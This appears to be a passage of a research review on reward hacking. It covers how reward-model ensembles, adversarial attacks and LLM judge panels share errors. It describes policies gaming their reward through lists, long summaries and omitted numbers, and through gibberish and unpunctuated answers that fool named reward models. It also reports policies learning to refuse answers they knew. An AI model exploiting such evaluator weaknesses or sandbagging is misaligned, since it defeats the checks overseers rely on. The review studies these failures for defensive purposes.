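In one test, the policy wrote several answers to each prompt, one reward model picked the best, and the others scored that answer. At all three sizes, reward models from the same checkpoint as the picker scored the answer higher than reward models from other checkpoints did. An answer that one reward model overrates is therefore more likely to fool others from the same checkpoint. When choosing from 16 answers, two reward models from different checkpoints picked different answers more than half the time.

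The team also trained a policy to write summaries and had pairs of reward models rank its outputs at intervals during training. Each pair's rankings agreed less as training continued, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was weak. Agreement was substantially lower between reward models from different checkpoints.

If models with the same pretraining share errors, averaging their scores should help less than averaging the scores of models pretrained separately. The table shows how often a summary chosen by 3-billion-parameter models beat one from the unassisted policy, according to a larger T5 reward model.

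| Reward used to choose | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| One reward model (average) | 85.3 |
| Mean of five from one checkpoint | 87.3 |
| Mean of five from five checkpoints | 90.0 |

A simple model shows why the last row is higher. Suppose the error of a reward model with pretraining seed $p$ and fine-tuning seed $f$ has three independent parts:

$$e_{p,f} = a + b_p + c_{p,f}$$

Here $a$ is common to all the reward models, $b_p$ comes from the checkpoint and $c_{p,f}$ comes from fine-tuning. If each part has a variance of 1, a single reward model's error has a variance of 3. Averaging five models from one checkpoint reduces only the variance from fine-tuning, which leaves 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2. Averaging five models from different checkpoints also reduces the variance from the checkpoint, but not from $a$, which leaves 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4.

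The advantage of separate checkpoints was significant for summaries but not for dialogue when a prompted PaLM 2 model judged the chosen answers. On a third task, which rewarded summaries for being consistent with their source, the two kinds of ensemble performed about equally well. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that every reward model for that task rewarded the same easy strategy of writing very little.

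Building ensembles from separate checkpoints also delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In some training runs, the larger T5 model's scores fell while the reward used in training kept rising. This was most common with single reward models and also common with ensembles built from one checkpoint. With ensembles built from five checkpoints, it happened only when the members were the smallest size.

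### Hacks that survived separate pretraining

Some habits earned high rewards from the whole ensemble. In dialogue, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data contained lists. After training with the ensemble as the reward, about half of the policy's answers did, and the same was true with three of its five members. Summaries doubled in length and copied much more from the source. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, whichever member supplied the reward.

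The ensemble members had the same architecture, pretraining corpus and fine-tuning data but no weights in common, so shared weights can't explain these hacks. The preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones, so each reward model could have learned to favour length, and training then exaggerated the preference. The lists are harder to explain, since they were equally common in preferred and rejected responses. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree usefully about outputs close to their training data but can all extrapolate in the same wrong way far from it.

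Shared fine-tuning data may also have caused the evaluator to miss some reward hacking. The larger T5 evaluator was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, and it detected less hacking than PaLM 2, which was not. The T5 evaluator came from a separate checkpoint, so using a separate base may not prevent shared errors when both models are trained on the same preferences. But PaLM 2 also differed from the T5 evaluator in model family and in how it gave verdicts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the shared data.

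### Attacks on newer reward models

In *Helping or Herding?*, hacks emerged from ordinary optimisation. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) instead searched for failures deliberately in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, by training a model to write responses that a target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored poorly.

In a controlled version, both reward models were built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and differed only in the order of their training data. For all 128 test prompts, the search still found answers that the target model rated above average but a much larger reward model rated among the worst. The two related models disagreed strongly about the answers the search kept. So sharing a checkpoint and training data does not guarantee that an answer that fools one model will fool the other equally.

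However, this method can't estimate how many weaknesses two reward models share, because it searches for disagreement and so misses answers that fool both, a limitation noted in the paper. In contrast, using an ensemble as the reward pushes the policy toward answers that all the members overrate, because those answers get the highest reward.

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three widely used reward models, and each had a different weakness. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward gave them to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gave them to answers without punctuation. Attacks transferred weakly in tests involving the Skywork model and not at all between the two Nemotron models.

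The Nemotron result is not evidence about a shared base. Both reward models come from NVIDIA, but their names indicate that one is built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and the other on NVIDIA's Nemotron-4. Part of the result also follows from the method. The attacks on the Skywork and 340B models used the 70B model as the second reward model, so the search favoured answers that the 70B model scored poorly. Within this pair, only attacks from the 70B model to the 340B model test transfer fairly.

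The same experiments also allow a comparison by lineage, although the paper does not present them as a test of lineage. The paper used human judges, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B to check that the attack answers were worse. An attack counted as successful if the reward model preferred the attack answer and the judge preferred an ordinary one. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Attacked reward model | Humans | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
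|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Gemma base) | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Nemotron 70B (Llama base) | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron 340B (Nemotron base) | 79 | 76 | 82 |

Llama 405B recognised the attacks on the Gemma and Nemotron bases at least as well as DeepSeek-R1 did, but it recognised far fewer of the attacks on the reward model from its own family. A weakness specific to the Llama family would explain this pattern, but a general weakness at recognising attacks would not.

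Another possible explanation is the type of flaw. Each reward model had a different weakness, so Llama 405B may simply overlook gibberish in the middle of a long answer, whichever model the attack targeted. It also seems to miss local damage to text in general. When a simpler attack swapped words for synonyms, Llama 405B judged only 1% or 2% of attempts successful against each of the three reward models, while DeepSeek-R1 judged 27% to 56% successful. Inserting the same gibberish into answers written to attack the Gemma-based model would help to separate the two explanations.

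Gibberish can also make up the whole answer. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained models to attack two 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward models, one built on Llama 3.1 and the other on Qwen3. The Llama-based one had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. The table compares mean scores for the gibberish with those for GPT-5's reference answers.

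| Reward model | GPT-5 answers | Gibberish, Llama attacker | Gibberish, Qwen attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based | 17.5 | 43.8 | 33.6 |
| Qwen-based | 8.1 | 16.9 | 14.8 |

Between 93% and 100% of the attack responses outscored the reference answer to the same prompt. Random strings of tokens scored below zero on average, so the reward models do not give high scores to gibberish in general, and the attacks had to find particular patterns.

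This crossed design shows no general advantage for attackers from the same family as the reward model, since the Llama attacker got higher scores from both reward models. But the same-family and cross-family attacks used different methods to convert the attacker's output into text, and this difference could mask a family effect.

Zhang and colleagues did not report testing whether gibberish found by attacking one reward model also scored highly on the other. Such transfer might be poor. In one attack on the Llama-based model, the first 1,792 tokens of the gibberish scored only about 7 on average, while the full 2,048 scored above 30. A pattern that works only when almost complete may be closely fitted to one model, like the adversarial suffixes that transferred poorly between the Llama 2 models.

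### The effective number of votes in a panel

Developers who can't find one reliable judge often use a panel, assuming its members will make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this assumption with nine models from seven families. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators chose.

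For each judge, Kohli recorded a 1 for every error and a 0 for every correct label, then calculated the correlation between each pair of judges. Suppose that every judge's errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\phi$. The average of $k$ judges' errors then has variance $\sigma^2[1 + (k-1)\phi]/k$, while the average of $n$ independent judges' errors would have variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*, a measure that Kohli took from survey statistics:

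$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi}$$

Three judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent votes. Kohli's nine judges had a mean correlation of 0.391, so they were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18. Adding judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. This number measures how much averaging reduces random variation, not how accurate the panel is.

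Correlated errors greatly reduced the panel's accuracy. Its majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions, about the same as its best member, Qwen3-32B, at 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges had the same error rates but voted independently, the panel reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected from independent judges. More elaborate ways of combining the votes hardly helped, and asking for written reasoning raised the correlation to 0.456.

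Some of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the annotators. On 22 of the 51 questions that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the "correct" label. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on questions where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, so ambiguous questions aren't the main cause.

Model family explains very little of the overlap. The two OpenAI models had an error correlation of 0.437 and the two Llama 4 models 0.435, compared with an average of 0.389 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603), GPT-4o with Claude (0.588), and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3 (0.564). By the formula, nine judges as correlated as the same-family pairs would be equivalent to 2.0 independent votes, and nine as correlated as the average pair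 from different families would be equivalent to 2.2.

Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family left seven judges worth 1.93 independent votes, below the average of 2.09 for groups of seven drawn from all nine. Kohli attributes this to selecting for accuracy, because the best judges tend to fail on the same hard questions. A developer who picks the strongest model from each provider may therefore get a less independent panel than the number of providers suggests.

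Two related pairs out of 36 are too few to measure a family effect well. The gap between same-family and cross-family correlations was larger on RewardBench, at 0.109 compared with 0.047. The panel also had no two judges fine-tuned from the same known checkpoint, so its results can't show what happens when judges share a base. They do show that unrelated judges make many of the same mistakes, which *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found.

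### A doubt shared by a jury

Judges can also share a tendency to reject right answers, and training can make that tendency systematic. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B policies to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The policies received a reward of 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". The judges saw no reference answers. They were too lenient at their normal settings, so the researchers raised the threshold until each judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

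At that threshold, the judges rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia. The Qwen3.5-9B judge rejected eleven of the Llama policy's twelve correct answers to such questions in the training set. After training, the policy refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known before, although none of the questions about them had appeared in training. When the researchers stopped it from saying "I don't know", it still gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

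Using several judges did not remove the problem, because four judges from four developers rejected many of the same correct answers. When any one judge rejected a correct answer on a popular subject, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. When that judge accepted the answer, at least two of the others rejected it only 17% to 29% of the time. Policies were then trained on the majority vote of five judges, which again accepted about 35% of answers. They refused to answer 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the questions about capitals of former states whose answers they had known.

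The jury separated right answers from wrong ones better than its members did, but its strictness may have wasted that advantage. With a looser threshold, chosen so that it accepted as many wrong answers as a moderately strict single judge, the jury rejected only two of the twelve training answers for Qwen and four for Llama, while the single judges rejected four to eight. The researchers did not train a policy with this looser jury, so whether it would have kept the category is unknown.

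These runs also offer a rough check for a family effect. The Qwen policy lost 82% of the former-state capitals under the Qwen judge and 53% to 64% under the judges from other families. But the Llama policy also lost the most under the Qwen judge, at 98% compared with 89% to 94% under the other judges. For both policies, the Qwen judge rejected more correct answers about former states than the other judges did. This explains at least part of the difference, and the Llama policy's losses were too close to 100% to show whether sharing a family explains the rest.

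### Ordinary mistakes and optimised answers

Two judges whose errors on ordinary answers are correlated may not share a weakness to optimised ones. Suppose both wrongly accept the same 10% of a policy's ordinary answers, but only the first also accepts a lone bracket. The untrained policy almost never writes a lone bracket, so the judges' errors look perfectly correlated. If the policy trains against the first judge and learns to answer with only a bracket, the second judge will reject every answer. Conversely, two judges with independent errors on ordinary answers could both accept the bracket. The formula would count them as two votes, but the second judge would add no protection against a policy that had learned to write it.

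In the experiments with former-state capitals, the two measures differed widely for the same judges. The judges overlapped heavily in the right answers they rejected. But when a policy had learned wrong answers during training, its own judge accepted them 34 percentage points more often than the other judges did. On new questions, the gap was only 3 points. Some gap on the training questions is expected, because training reinforced whatever the policy's own judge accepted. Even so, many of the wrong answers the policy learned worked less well on the other judges.

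Optimisation can also find shared weaknesses, as it did with the lists and long summaries in *Helping or Herding?*. Zhou's panel of judges from three families still accepted more than half of a trained policy's wrong answers. The kind of weakness that training finds depends partly on the reward. A policy trained against one judge can exploit that judge's quirks, but one trained against a panel has to find something that works on most of its members.

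A low error rate on ordinary answers does not rule out such a weakness. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 86% under a correct checker.

To find out how much protection a panel gives during training, a developer would have to calculate the panel's effective number of votes on the outputs of a policy trained against it, not just on a fixed benchmark. Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 of their pretrained checkpoints, so a researcher could isolate the effect of a shared base. This would involve training a policy against one reward model, then comparing how often the policy's answers fool a second fine-tune of the same checkpoint and an equally accurate fine-tune of a different one.
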